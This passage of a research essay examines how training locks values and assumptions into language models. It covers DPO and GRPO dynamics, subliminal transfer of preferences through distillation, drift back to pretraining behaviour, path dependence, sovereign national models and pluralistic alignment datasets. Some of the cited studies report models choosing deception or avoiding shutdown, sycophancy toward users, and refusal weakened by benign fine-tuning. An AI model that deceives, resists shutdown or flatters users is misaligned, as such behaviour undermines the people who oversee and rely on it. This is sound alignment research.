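Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model toward the same target answers regardless of what it answered before. A second round of SFT restored equal agreement with each group in every copy of the model when each group supplied 40% to 60% of the training answers.

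By the formula for perfect preference optimization, DPO multiplies a model's starting odds by the odds in the training data raised to the power 1/β. Balanced data have odds of 1, so the starting preference remains. Suppose a model gives the Republican answer 99% of the time. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the share q of Democratic answers needed to reach even odds satisfies

(q / (1 − q))¹⁰ = 99,

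which gives q = 61%. If the model starts at 99.99%, q rises to 72%. The experiment roughly matched this prediction. A Llama model that had seen only Republican answers during SFT needed about 70% Democratic answers in DPO to reach balance. This also fits the finding by Bhatia and colleagues that DPO strengthened an existing stance more easily than it reversed one.

GRPO can reward an answer only if the model sometimes gives it. For each of the eight answers, training uses

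advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

GRPO trains a model on the differences in reward among its eight answers to a question, so the model learns nothing when all eight are the same. A model that gives the Democratic answer 10% of the time has a 57% chance of giving it at least once in eight attempts, but at 0.1% the chance is below 1%. The Llama model trained only on Republican answers stayed Republican after GRPO, even when only Democratic answers earned a reward.

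The same lack of variety may explain why the sequence with the least amplification was also among the hardest to reverse. DPO made the models very confident in their answers, so GRPO had few differing answers to compare. A developer who checked only how closely a model followed its latest training data would therefore miss how much of an earlier preference it had kept.

The reversal tests used only questions about party politics that the training data covered, so a developer who wants to rebalance a model this way has to know which questions to include. The majority answers also represent the groups only crudely, because Democrats and Republicans often had similar ranges of opinion even where their most common answers differed. All the questions came from American surveys, and no model had more than about 8 billion parameters.

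### Prompts and small corrections

Liu and colleagues also tested how easily prompts could change the models' answers on party questions. Prompts that mentioned the other party's answer, or said that most people or researchers chose it, switched only 4% of the Llama models' party-aligned answers and 13% of the Qwen models'. Direct orders to print the number of that answer switched 15% and 23%, respectively.

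This is weak evidence that the preferences were deeply entrenched. A model that doesn't print a number when told to probably has trouble following instructions in general. These models started as base models and learned little except how to answer survey questions. Prompts work much better on commercial assistants, whose answers moved considerably closer to a country's survey results when Daryani and colleagues named the country in the prompt.

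Fine-tuning on just 40 examples from other questions had a larger effect, switching 37% of the Llama models' answers and 33% of the Qwen models'. It switched more answers in models that later training had already moved away from their original preference (55% for Qwen and 64% for OLMo) than in models that had kept theirs (20% and 26%). Two models that give the same survey answers can therefore differ in how easily a little more training changes those answers.

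### Preferences passed to student models

A preference can also pass from a "teacher" model to a "student" through distillation. Liu and colleagues had Llama models with opposite preferences answer 5,000 questions each from three sources: common-sense sentence puzzles, the MMLU exam and school mathematics problems. They trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers, then asked the students the opinion questions.

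For each pair of opposite teachers, the measure was one student's agreement score minus the other's. On average, students leaned in their teachers' directions for every training sequence, type of group, student model and source of questions. Results on the mathematics problems are stronger evidence of hidden transfer than those on MMLU, which contains some questions about morals and society whose answers could express opinions openly.

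Earlier experiments by Cloud and colleagues found a similar effect, called subliminal learning. A teacher model instructed to love cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on them became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect appears most consistently when teacher and student come from the same model, so the transfer from Llama to Qwen and OLMo is surprising. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a student can acquire traits related to its teacher's, which a test for the original trait alone can miss.

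The effect may depend on the training method. Liu and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition's "rank" sets its size. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the transfer of animal preferences was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

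The hidden transfer also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student, trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction, named wolves in 50% of answers when the researchers kept that instruction and in 13% when they removed it. The rate before training was 9%. Nief and colleagues found no such transfer with Llama 3.1, the model that Liu and colleagues used as a teacher. The two experiments used different training texts and traits, so the conflict remains unresolved. It is unclear how much hidden transfer to expect from ordinary distillation until someone repeats the opinion experiment while training all the students' parameters.

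### Whether models return to their pretraining behaviour

Fine-tuning may also wear off when developers train a model further. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this "elasticity" and explain it through data compression. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it well, but a model of limited size cannot fit every text perfectly. Fitting the larger dataset does more to reduce the total error. If a small amount of new training then disturbs the model, their theorem predicts roughly that

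loss of fit to the small dataset / loss of fit to the large dataset ≈ size of the large dataset / size of the small dataset.

Tice and colleagues' experiment used 550 billion tokens of pretraining and 4 billion of SFT. At that ratio, further training would worsen the model's fit to the SFT data about 140 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining data to a stiff spring and the SFT data to a weak one joined to its end, where the weak one stretches more.

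The theorem treats the model as if it had learned from all the data together. But developers train in stages, and fine-tuning usually does not reuse the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues also assume a particular statistical distribution for the data, and they name this assumption as the theory's main limitation.

In one experiment, researchers saved copies of a model at successive points during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then trained each copy on another's answers. Training a later copy on an earlier one's answers produced a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny. This might reflect the influence of pretraining, but it might also be because the later copy had recently passed through the earlier state.

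In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training scored better at first, but their scores fell faster before the decline slowed. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and after more pretraining. Some decline was inevitable because the models were being trained in the opposite direction, and a finished model does not drift back by itself.

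Later work casts doubt on the idea that the pull always leads back to pretraining. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for how the probability a of a desired kind of answer changes during SFT. In its simplest form,

change ∝ a(1 − a) · [d − a·C₁ + (1 − a)·C₂].

Here d measures how strongly the new data favour the desired answers. C₁ measures how concentrated the model's desired answers are on a few wordings, and C₂ measures the same for its undesired answers. If both equal C, the last two terms add up to −0.8C when a is 0.9 and to +0.8C when a is 0.1. These terms therefore work against whichever kind of answer currently dominates, even if that kind came from pretraining.

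Huang and colleagues found such reversals in experiments on safety, harmful behaviour and sentiment. They also found that after later training had hidden a behaviour, models relearned it faster than they had first learned it. So fine-tuning can leave lasting traces too, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that 40 examples could undo a reversal in their models.

Further training also does not always undo earlier training. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), training on harmless data weakened models' refusal of harmful requests in 22 of 40 runs and left it intact in 18. Where refusal weakened, most of the measured internal change came within the first 200 examples. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this kind of weakening to the examples whose target answers differ most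 from what the model would have said. If that is right, developers could preserve a correction by choosing later training data carefully.

### What survives from pretraining

Tice and colleagues tested the influence of pretraining by training models from scratch and varying only the text about AI in the training data. The models then chose between two actions for an AI assistant, one of them harmful, in scenarios involving, for example, deception or avoiding shutdown. A base model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%.

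The difference remained after both models went through the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO). When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AI.

Documents about badly behaved AI had a less lasting effect. They raised harmful choices from 45% to 51% in the base model, but after post-training that model behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

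Developers may be able to get most of the benefit without pretraining again. Models trained on documents showing good AI behaviour throughout pretraining made harmful choices in 13.2% of cases after post-training, compared with 15.2% for models trained on them only in a final 1 billion tokens. Adding the documents lowered average scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points. But replacing an assumption that appears in billions of ordinary documents might take much more text than adding examples of good AI behaviour. The post-training data also focused on other risks, such as toxic answers, so it did not directly oppose what the models had learned in pretraining.

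Other evidence suggests that some behaviours survive further training better than others. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that training for helpfulness weakened the compassion for animals that a Llama model had learned from synthetic documents late in pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that the last part of pretraining affected how models later learned to refuse requests, but found no stable effect on broader values, because the results reversed when the researchers scored the answers differently.

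*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how often a model gives in to its user from which questions it gives in on. A model could already give in often during pretraining, but the questions it gave in on then did little to predict the final pattern. On a scale where 1 is an exact match with that pattern, pretraining versions scored at most 0.15. The two post-trained versions of OLMo 3 7B scored 0.53 and 0.89 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and just over 0.9 after direct preference optimization (DPO). Pretraining can therefore make a model prone to giving in, while post-training determines on which questions it does so.

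### Opinions and ontology

A model's opinions on known questions are the easiest assumptions to reverse, because a developer can write down the alternative answer, train the model on it cheaply and measure the result. General tendencies are harder to reverse because they can appear on questions that the new training data don't cover.

None of these experiments tested whether training can change a model's ontology. They measured survey opinions, sentiment, refusals, agreement with users, the conduct of AI systems and compassion for animals. Compassion comes closest because it concerns which beings matter, but training can increase a model's compassion for animals without changing its view of what an animal is.

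An ontological assumption often shapes answers to questions about other subjects. A model that assumes trees are separate organisms might advise a forester to remove weak trees without considering whether neighbouring trees depend on them. A researcher could adapt the opinion experiment by writing two answers to each forestry question, one treating trees as separate organisms and the other as parts of a network. The researcher could then train models on different mixtures of these answers and ask them about city parks, gardening or how to draw a tree, to see whether the assumption carries over.

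Liu and colleagues' results suggest that SFT might change the forestry answers much more than the others. Continued pretraining might change the other answers more than SFT would. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding the documents about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining also reduced harmful choices from 40% to 6% on a separate set of questions that the researchers hadn't written documents for.

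## Shared components, and whether national and community models escape them

A developer can change its own model by retraining it while everyone else keeps building on the same web text, base models and benchmarks. An assumption could therefore persist across the industry even if every company could remove it from its own products. Economists' work on path dependence helps show when this is likely.

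### How early choices can decide later ones

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time. The drivers don't care which side of the road they use, but each side becomes more attractive as more people choose it. If one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone ends up driving on it. Arthur points out that nobody could have predicted which side would win, and that the winner need not be the better one.

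*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) analysed technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Suppose technologies A and B compete for newcomers who arrive one at a time, each equally likely to prefer either. The payoffs below follow an example in Puffert's *Path Dependence*, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters of A and B.

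| Newcomer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + 0.1·n_A | 8 + 0.1·n_B |
| Prefers B | 8 + 0.1·n_A | 10 + 0.1·n_B |

Someone who prefers B will still choose A if

8 + 0.1·n_A > 10 + 0.1·n_B,

which is true once A is more than 20 adopters ahead. From then on every newcomer chooses A. Before that point, the lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, so *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats it as a random walk between two barriers. If A and B start level, each has an even chance of winning. Once A is 10 ahead, its chance is about three in four.

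Small incentives achieve little after lock-in. When A is 50 adopters ahead, even a newcomer who prefers B gets 3 units more from A, so a subsidy of 1 for B changes nobody's choice. The market can also settle on the worse technology. Suppose A is worth 10 + 0.1·n_A to everyone and B is worth 4 + 0.3·n_B. The first newcomer chooses A, and so does everyone after. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if people had chosen it instead.

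Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people who foresee a better outcome have a reason to bring it about. For example, the owner of B could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Puffert replied that people often cannot foresee the payoffs. This is a particular problem with worldviews. Users who do not notice that a tree lacks roots will not ask for them, so a company has little to gain from changing the picture.

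Railways show that a design choice can outlast the equipment it was first made for. The British engineer George Stephenson set his rails 1.435 metres apart because he was used to that width from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have usually favoured wider tracks, but more than half of the world's railway routes still use Stephenson's width. None of the original equipment remains in service, but railways rarely replace all their track and trains at once, so each new train or section of track has to fit what is already there.

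### Which components last

Reuse in AI development has some of the same effects. When many teams train on a corpus, they publish cleaned versions of it and recipes for using it. People write software and tutorials for a popular base model, and a popular benchmark has years of earlier scores to compare against. A team can also use text written by existing models to save the cost of hiring writers.

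*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One Granite 3.1 model from IBM has 146 descendants. Developers made 18 of them directly from it, of which five are fine-tuned and 13 are compressed copies. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads on the site go to models at least two rounds of adaptation away from an original.

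But base models lose their position quickly. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis of 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. European models, mainly Mistral's, went from 58% to 4% in about two years. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Meta's share of the text processed by the ten most used open models fell from 37% to zero in a year.

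Qwen's overtaking of Llama is the best evidence against lock-in. In Arthur's simple model, no rival could have overtaken a leader as far ahead as Llama once was. But a base model is a file, and a team can start its next project from a different one without waiting for anyone else to switch, whereas a railway that changed its gauge alone would cut itself off from its neighbours. Still, the change only replaced one dominant supplier with another, and Qwen's share is now higher than Llama's ever was. The figures also include derivatives that hardly anyone uses.

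Other components have lasted longer.

| Component | What has lasted | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Common Crawl, a source for GPT-3 in 2020 and for Switzerland's Apertus in 2025 | Filters, and the share of languages other than English |
| Network design | The transformer, from 2017 | Details within each layer |
| Tokenizers | A vocabulary usually stays with a model and its derivatives | OpenAI and Meta chose larger vocabularies for newer models |
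| Base models | Llama still accounts for about a tenth of new derivatives | Mistral, Llama and Qwen led in turn |
| Benchmarks | ImageNet (2009) and MMLU (2020) | SuperGLUE replaced GLUE, a language test, after about a year |
| Model-written data | Alpaca (2023), which researchers still used in 2025 | Newer models write newer collections |
| Company principles | Broad aims such as helpfulness | Anthropic replaced its 2023 constitution in 2026 |

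The web archive and the network design have stayed in use through every change of leading model. A developer who switches from Llama to Qwen may also keep much the same default values, because Qwen's default answers, like those of the other models in *Speak vs. Know*, were closest to American ones. The survey comparisons do not show whether this similarity comes from shared web text, similar post-training or something else.

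### Regional models built on existing ones

Many countries now have their own language models, often called regional or sovereign models. The cheapest way to make one is to train an existing model further on local text. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six Indian models with six global ones, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on both values and knowledge of everyday practices.

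The first comparison of values used the Inglehart–Welzel map, and no model landed in India's part of it. With default prompts, every Indian model was further from India than the United States was.

They then used 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans give different answers, and calculated

tilt = (similarity to India − similarity to US) / (1 − similarity between India and US).

A tilt of 1 means a model fully matches Indian opinion, and −1 means it fully matches American opinion. None of the Indian models leaned significantly towards India. Without the division, three leaned towards the United States and the other three were roughly neutral. Sarvam-M, one of the strongest Indian models, had a tilt of −0.22, which put it closer to American opinion than the Mistral model it was built on.

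"Close to American values" is an imperfect summary of these results. When a survey asked about military rule, 30% of Indians called it very good and 17% very bad, while 63% of Americans called it very bad. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, so it favored the majority American answer far more heavily than Americans did. A developer might also not want a model to copy local opinion on this question.

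For four of the Indian models, the researchers could compare cultural knowledge before and after the local training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Original → Indian model | Questions about India | Questions about the US |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 |

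Sarvam-M scored 35% on Indian etiquette, barely above chance, while the Mistral model scored 61%. For example, Sarvam-M accepted passing the salt with only the left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful.

Some of this decline may reflect general damage to the models, since accuracy usually fell on American questions too. The researchers compared the Indian models with the original companies' instruction-tuned versions, which may be better at answering multiple-choice questions. They also counted invalid replies as wrong. The results show that local fine-tuning did not reliably add cultural knowledge, but they are weaker evidence that it removed any.

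Agarwal and colleagues also had 115 Indians write short texts, most of them with AI suggestions. Sarvam-M typically suggested Diwali as a favourite festival, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian, and it proposed a barbecue to someone writing about India's Independence Day. When the researchers told Sarvam-M that the user was Indian, all its first suggestions were Indian, but it still described them in stock phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

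The researchers blame the training data. The developers of three of the six Indian models machine-translated English instruction data into Indian languages, so the Hindi examples used to train those models were originally written for English speakers.

Models from other countries have had mixed results. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions from citizenship tests, school exams and similar sources in six languages. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B scored 85% on the Chinese questions, ahead of GPT-4o's 82%. HyperCLOVA X, which the South Korean company Naver trained largely on Korean text, scored 72% on the Korean questions, compared with 88% for GPT-4o and 56% and 57% for large Chinese and French models.

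The two models adapted from Llama 3 did worse. Typhoon, from Thailand, scored 46% on Thai questions, compared with 73% for GPT-4o. A Nordic model from Sweden scored below American, French and Chinese models on questions about Norway. Both have only 8 billion parameters, so their size may explain their low scores as much as their origin does. Official exams test what a state wants its citizens to know, which may differ from what those citizens value.

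Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, collected values from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Asking models to play members of these communities brought their answers closer to the human ones, whether the models were general, regional or culturally fine-tuned. But even small random groups of real members represented their communities better than the models did.

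### Models pretrained afresh

Pretraining a new model discards whatever the old parameters contained, but the new model can still learn from the same text. Of the six Indian models, only Krutrim-2 may have been built this way. Agarwal and colleagues say it "seems to be pre-trained from scratch". It also leaned towards American opinion, but one uncertain case is weak evidence about the method in general.

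Later work at the company behind Krutrim-2 shows how shared components can return through the training data. *BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla et al., 2025) describes a synthetic pretraining corpus of 540 billion tokens for ten Indian languages. About 70% is based on English documents, and another 10% is translated from English texts that a Mistral model generated. Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Krutrim-2 generated part of the rest, and Google's Gemini labelled the examples for the quality classifier. The team looked for documents about India, and many Indians write in English, but a model trained on this corpus will still learn much of its Hindi or Tamil from other companies' models.

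Even data meant to represent other values can come from the same few models. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 to turn survey answers from 20 countries into training examples, all in English.

**Apertus.** Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they pretrained it on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. They excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including from earlier crawls. They also published the training code and scripts for reconstructing the data, so others can check or change their choices.

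Apertus has new parameters, a different mix of languages and stricter rules on consent, but its developers still relied on many shared components. Its multilingual text comes from FineWeb-2, which is drawn from Common Crawl, the web archive most other developers use. The team also extended NVIDIA's training software and adapted Mistral's tokenizer.

Training time grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. At the rate of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs, training the larger Apertus model would take about 5.5 million processor hours, or $11 million at $2 an hour. That estimate leaves out staff, failed attempts and the smaller model.

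Apertus did better on multilingual benchmarks than other fully open models of similar size. Those benchmarks mainly measure knowledge and skill, so they do not show whether its default values are closer to those of Swiss people. The team wrote a Swiss AI Charter to guide post-training on controversial topics, so users can at least see which principles it chose.

The project is still active. CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026 and said regular updates would follow. The new version accepts images and can reason step by step, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). A local company has fine-tuned the smaller original model to translate documents for the canton of Ticino, as EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes. Hack Apertus is running a series of programming events until May 2027.

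**GPT-NL**, led by the Dutch research organisation TNO, puts more weight on permission. The government gave it €13.5 million in 2023. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public part of the training data contains 36 billion Dutch tokens that no other pretraining corpus has. It also contains 207 billion tokens of English, 232 billion of computer code and 48 billion of German and Danish, so the new Dutch text makes up only about 7% of the total.

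The licensing rules excluded most of the web. Some of the replacement text comes from Dutch archives and is at least 100 years old, which raises the risk of value-lock. The team also machine-translated English and Spanish YouTube transcripts and used Microsoft's Phi-4 to reword facts from Wikidata. The resulting Dutch text may not reflect Dutch points of view. The first version of the model was also trained on text licensed privately from publishers, so its full training mix may be more balanced than the public part.

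**Te Hiku Media**, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, chose a narrower task, speech recognition. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022 that about 2,500 people had recorded 310 hours of Māori speech for the broadcaster in ten days. The first model trained on the recordings transcribed Māori with 86% accuracy. A seven-year government grant of NZ$13 million, awarded in 2019, paid for further work, and by 2024 NVIDIA was reporting 92% accuracy.

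Te Hiku built the newer system with NVIDIA's software but keeps control of the recordings. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) and requires any use of the data to benefit Māori. That control covers only Te Hiku's own recordings, and OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model on more than 1,300 hours of Māori audio from the web. A transcription tool also has less influence than a chatbot on the worldview expressed, because the speaker supplies the content.

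### Governments that prescribe values

A government can also use national AI policy to lock in a worldview. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that calls for overthrowing the socialist system or undermines national unity.

A technical document from 2024, which became a national standard in November 2025, turns these rules into tests. The 2024 version required companies to keep at least 2,000 test questions, and a model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The permitted set included questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a company had to train its model to give acceptable answers about politics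 rather than avoid the subject altogether. The tests therefore influence development in the same way as other benchmarks, except that a company must pass them to operate.

The rules apply to services in mainland China, but people elsewhere build on Chinese models that may have learned the approved answers. Developers can undo some of that training. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. As with other fine-tuning, the company had to know which topics to cover.

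The United States has used its power as a customer through a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

The only ideological dogma the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion, under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model could therefore look partisan if it uses these concepts to explain a pay gap and neutral if it explains the gap only by individual choices, though both explanations make assumptions about what causes social differences. The order is much narrower than China's rules, because it covers only government purchases and allows ideological judgements that a user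 asks for or can readily see. But if a separate government version costs too much, a company might sell the same adjusted model to everyone.

Even a government that only wanted a model to reflect its own people would have to choose which people. Yao and colleagues found that differences between demographic groups within a culture could be about as large as differences between cultures. When models played members of a community, their answers were usually closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what they valued themselves. The models also matched adults under 45 better than older people and, in Singapore, the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. A model trained to express one set of national values could therefore replace a foreign outlook with one that many citizens do not share.

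## Training and prompting models to represent many values

Developers can try to make a single model represent several sets of values instead of replacing one set with another, an approach researchers call pluralistic alignment. According to Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a different goal in 2025, saying that ChatGPT should "reflect that weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". A weighted average is still a single position, and it depends on the weights somebody chooses.

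### Three aims

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three things that a pluralistic model could do:

- Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that people treat as acceptable in public debate.
- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a perspective that somebody has requested.
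- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in a chosen population give it.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the aims with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In its hypothetical population, 50% want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access. A model could answer as follows.

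| Aim | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Overton | Explains the case for each of the three positions |
| Steerable | When told to put people with limited mobility first, recommends an expansion that exempts their vehicles |
| Distributional | Over 100 separate replies, recommends a broad expansion about 50 times, exemptions about 30 times and no change about 20 times |

Each aim has a drawback. An Overton answer can make a rare view look as common as a popular one, and somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. Steering helps only users who know which perspective to ask for. A distributional model is better suited to simulating a survey than to giving advice, because each user normally sees one reply, so one user in five would hear only the case against change.

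Ordinary post-training works against the distributional aim because it can turn a modest majority for one answer into near-unanimity in the model's responses. It may suit the Overton aim better. Ziems and colleagues cite a suggestion that long chatbot replies already tend to mention several perspectives, though Sorensen and colleagues wanted more research on this.

A model can also match a population overall while misrepresenting every group in it. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time. A model that reverses the two figures still gets the overall share of 50% right, but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. Anyone who claims a model is pluralistic therefore has to specify whose answers it should match.

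All three answers about car-free streets treat a street as a way of getting around. A model could therefore meet every aim and still miss the other meanings Mushkani describes, such as refuge or memory.

### Where the data come from

To train or test such models, developers need evidence of what different people prefer. Three datasets collect it in different ways.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | PLURAL |
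|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 75 | 5 | 20 |
| People | About 1,500 | About 3,500 | 2,000 (100 per country) |
| Source of the preferences | People judged chatbot replies | People compared chatbot replies | People answered a values survey, and language models wrote the replies |
| Main skews | Over 40% from the US or UK, over 65% white, highly educated | Few countries | All text in English, written by three companies' models |

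PRISM's participants come from 75 countries, but some countries have very few. According to Agarwal and colleagues, who built PLURAL, it includes nine people from India, nine from Japan, one each from Brazil and Malaysia, and none from Zimbabwe. They also object that PRISM and Community Alignment mostly record which general-purpose reply people liked, which is little evidence of their values.

PLURAL instead starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which contains interviews with 156,658 people in 92 countries. Agarwal and colleagues took 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. Of the survey's 59 groups of questions, they kept the 41 about how people should behave or what they should pursue, and discarded those about perceptions of the world, personal practices, and foundational beliefs about the self and the universe. That makes sense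 for a dataset about values, but it removes many of the answers that would reveal a respondent's ontology.

The remaining steps turned the survey answers into training data:

1. A language model received one person's demographic details and their answers to one group of questions.
2. It wrote five requests for advice that this person might make. For each, it wrote a reply that fitted the person's answers and another that contradicted them.
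3. A second prompt expanded both replies to the length of a normal chatbot answer.

In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions. The preferred reply advises against it and suggests reporting the danger through official channels. Five comparisons for each of 41 groups and 2,000 people would total 410,000, but the paper reports roughly 500,000.

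The researchers read 50 comparisons and judged that 98% reflected the person's survey answers. Some details were wrong, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. They also trained a classifier to predict which of five countries a person came from. It was right 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% using the synthetic comparisons, so the comparisons preserved most of the differences between countries.

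### What training on PLURAL changed

Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the copies against GLOBE, a study of middle managers in 62 societies that scores each society on nine cultural dimensions. One dimension is how strongly a society rewards performance. The models answered 900 dilemmas, such as whether to base bonuses on merit or share them equally, and GPT-5 Mini scored each answer from 1 to 7. The measure was

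error = average over nine dimensions of |model's mean score − country's score|.

Training with PLURAL reduced the error for every country, by amounts ranging from 15.7% for Japan to 27.7% for India, where it fell from 1.304 to 0.943. The 27.7% figure is relative to the unmodified Llama model, although the paper's abstract describes it as a gain over "strong baselines". Training on Community Alignment, which supplied more examples for both India and Brazil, helped moderately for India but not for Brazil. In two Qwen models, PLURAL reduced the error for Brazil by only 6% to 7%.

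In one test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan read pairs of replies and chose the one more typical of values in their country. They chose the PLURAL model's reply over the unmodified model's with an estimated probability of 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be chance. Against the model trained on Community Alignment, the overall figure was 57%, which could also be chance. The test used the 36 dilemmas on which the models' automated scores differed most, so people would probably notice less difference in ordinary use. The Indian and Brazilian evaluators were also mostly male and under 30.

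The trained models remained far too similar to one another. On the GLOBE scale, the five countries differ from each other by 0.494 on average, but their models differed by only 0.089, or 18% as much. DPO was partly responsible. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred replies preserved more of the variation, 23% after one pass through the data and 30% after two.

Much of the improvement seems not to have been specific to any country. If another country's model differed from the Indian one by the average of 0.089, its error for India would be at most 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032, still 21% lower than the unmodified model's error. Training on PLURAL seems to have moved all the models in a similar direction, with smaller adjustments for each country.

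The dataset also reproduces views that many developers would not want a chatbot to endorse. If a respondent thought bribery was justifiable or that men should have more right to a job than women, the preferred reply argues for that view. Scores for gender equality hardly changed after training, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that Llama's earlier safety training limited the change. Survey data cannot settle whether this is a failure to represent a country or a sensible limit, because that is a moral question.

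### Country prompts and individual votes

A developer can add a line to the prompt saying where the user lives or whose perspective the model should adopt, instead of training a model for every country. In the PLURAL experiments, telling Llama the user's country reduced the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%, too little to rule out chance. Supplying the country's nine GLOBE scores often gave no improvement over the unmodified model, even though the test used the same scores.

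Neither prompt had the model answer as someone from that country, an approach that worked better for GPT-5.4 in Wedgwood and colleagues' tests. Even a prompt that shifts a model's average answer may not restore the variety of opinion within a country, and researchers disagree about how well prompts can do this.

Developers can also combine prompts with training. For a competition, Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026) trained one Llama model on value questions from China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka, with a different prompt for each country (*PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*). Five people had answered each Indonesian question. Training on the majority answer gave 65.1% accuracy, while training on all five votes separately gave 68.9%. With separate votes, a 3–2 split teaches the model a ratio of 60 to 40 rather than a single correct answer. The accuracy score counted only one answer per question,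 so it does not show whether the model reproduced the split.

### Protecting the worst-off group

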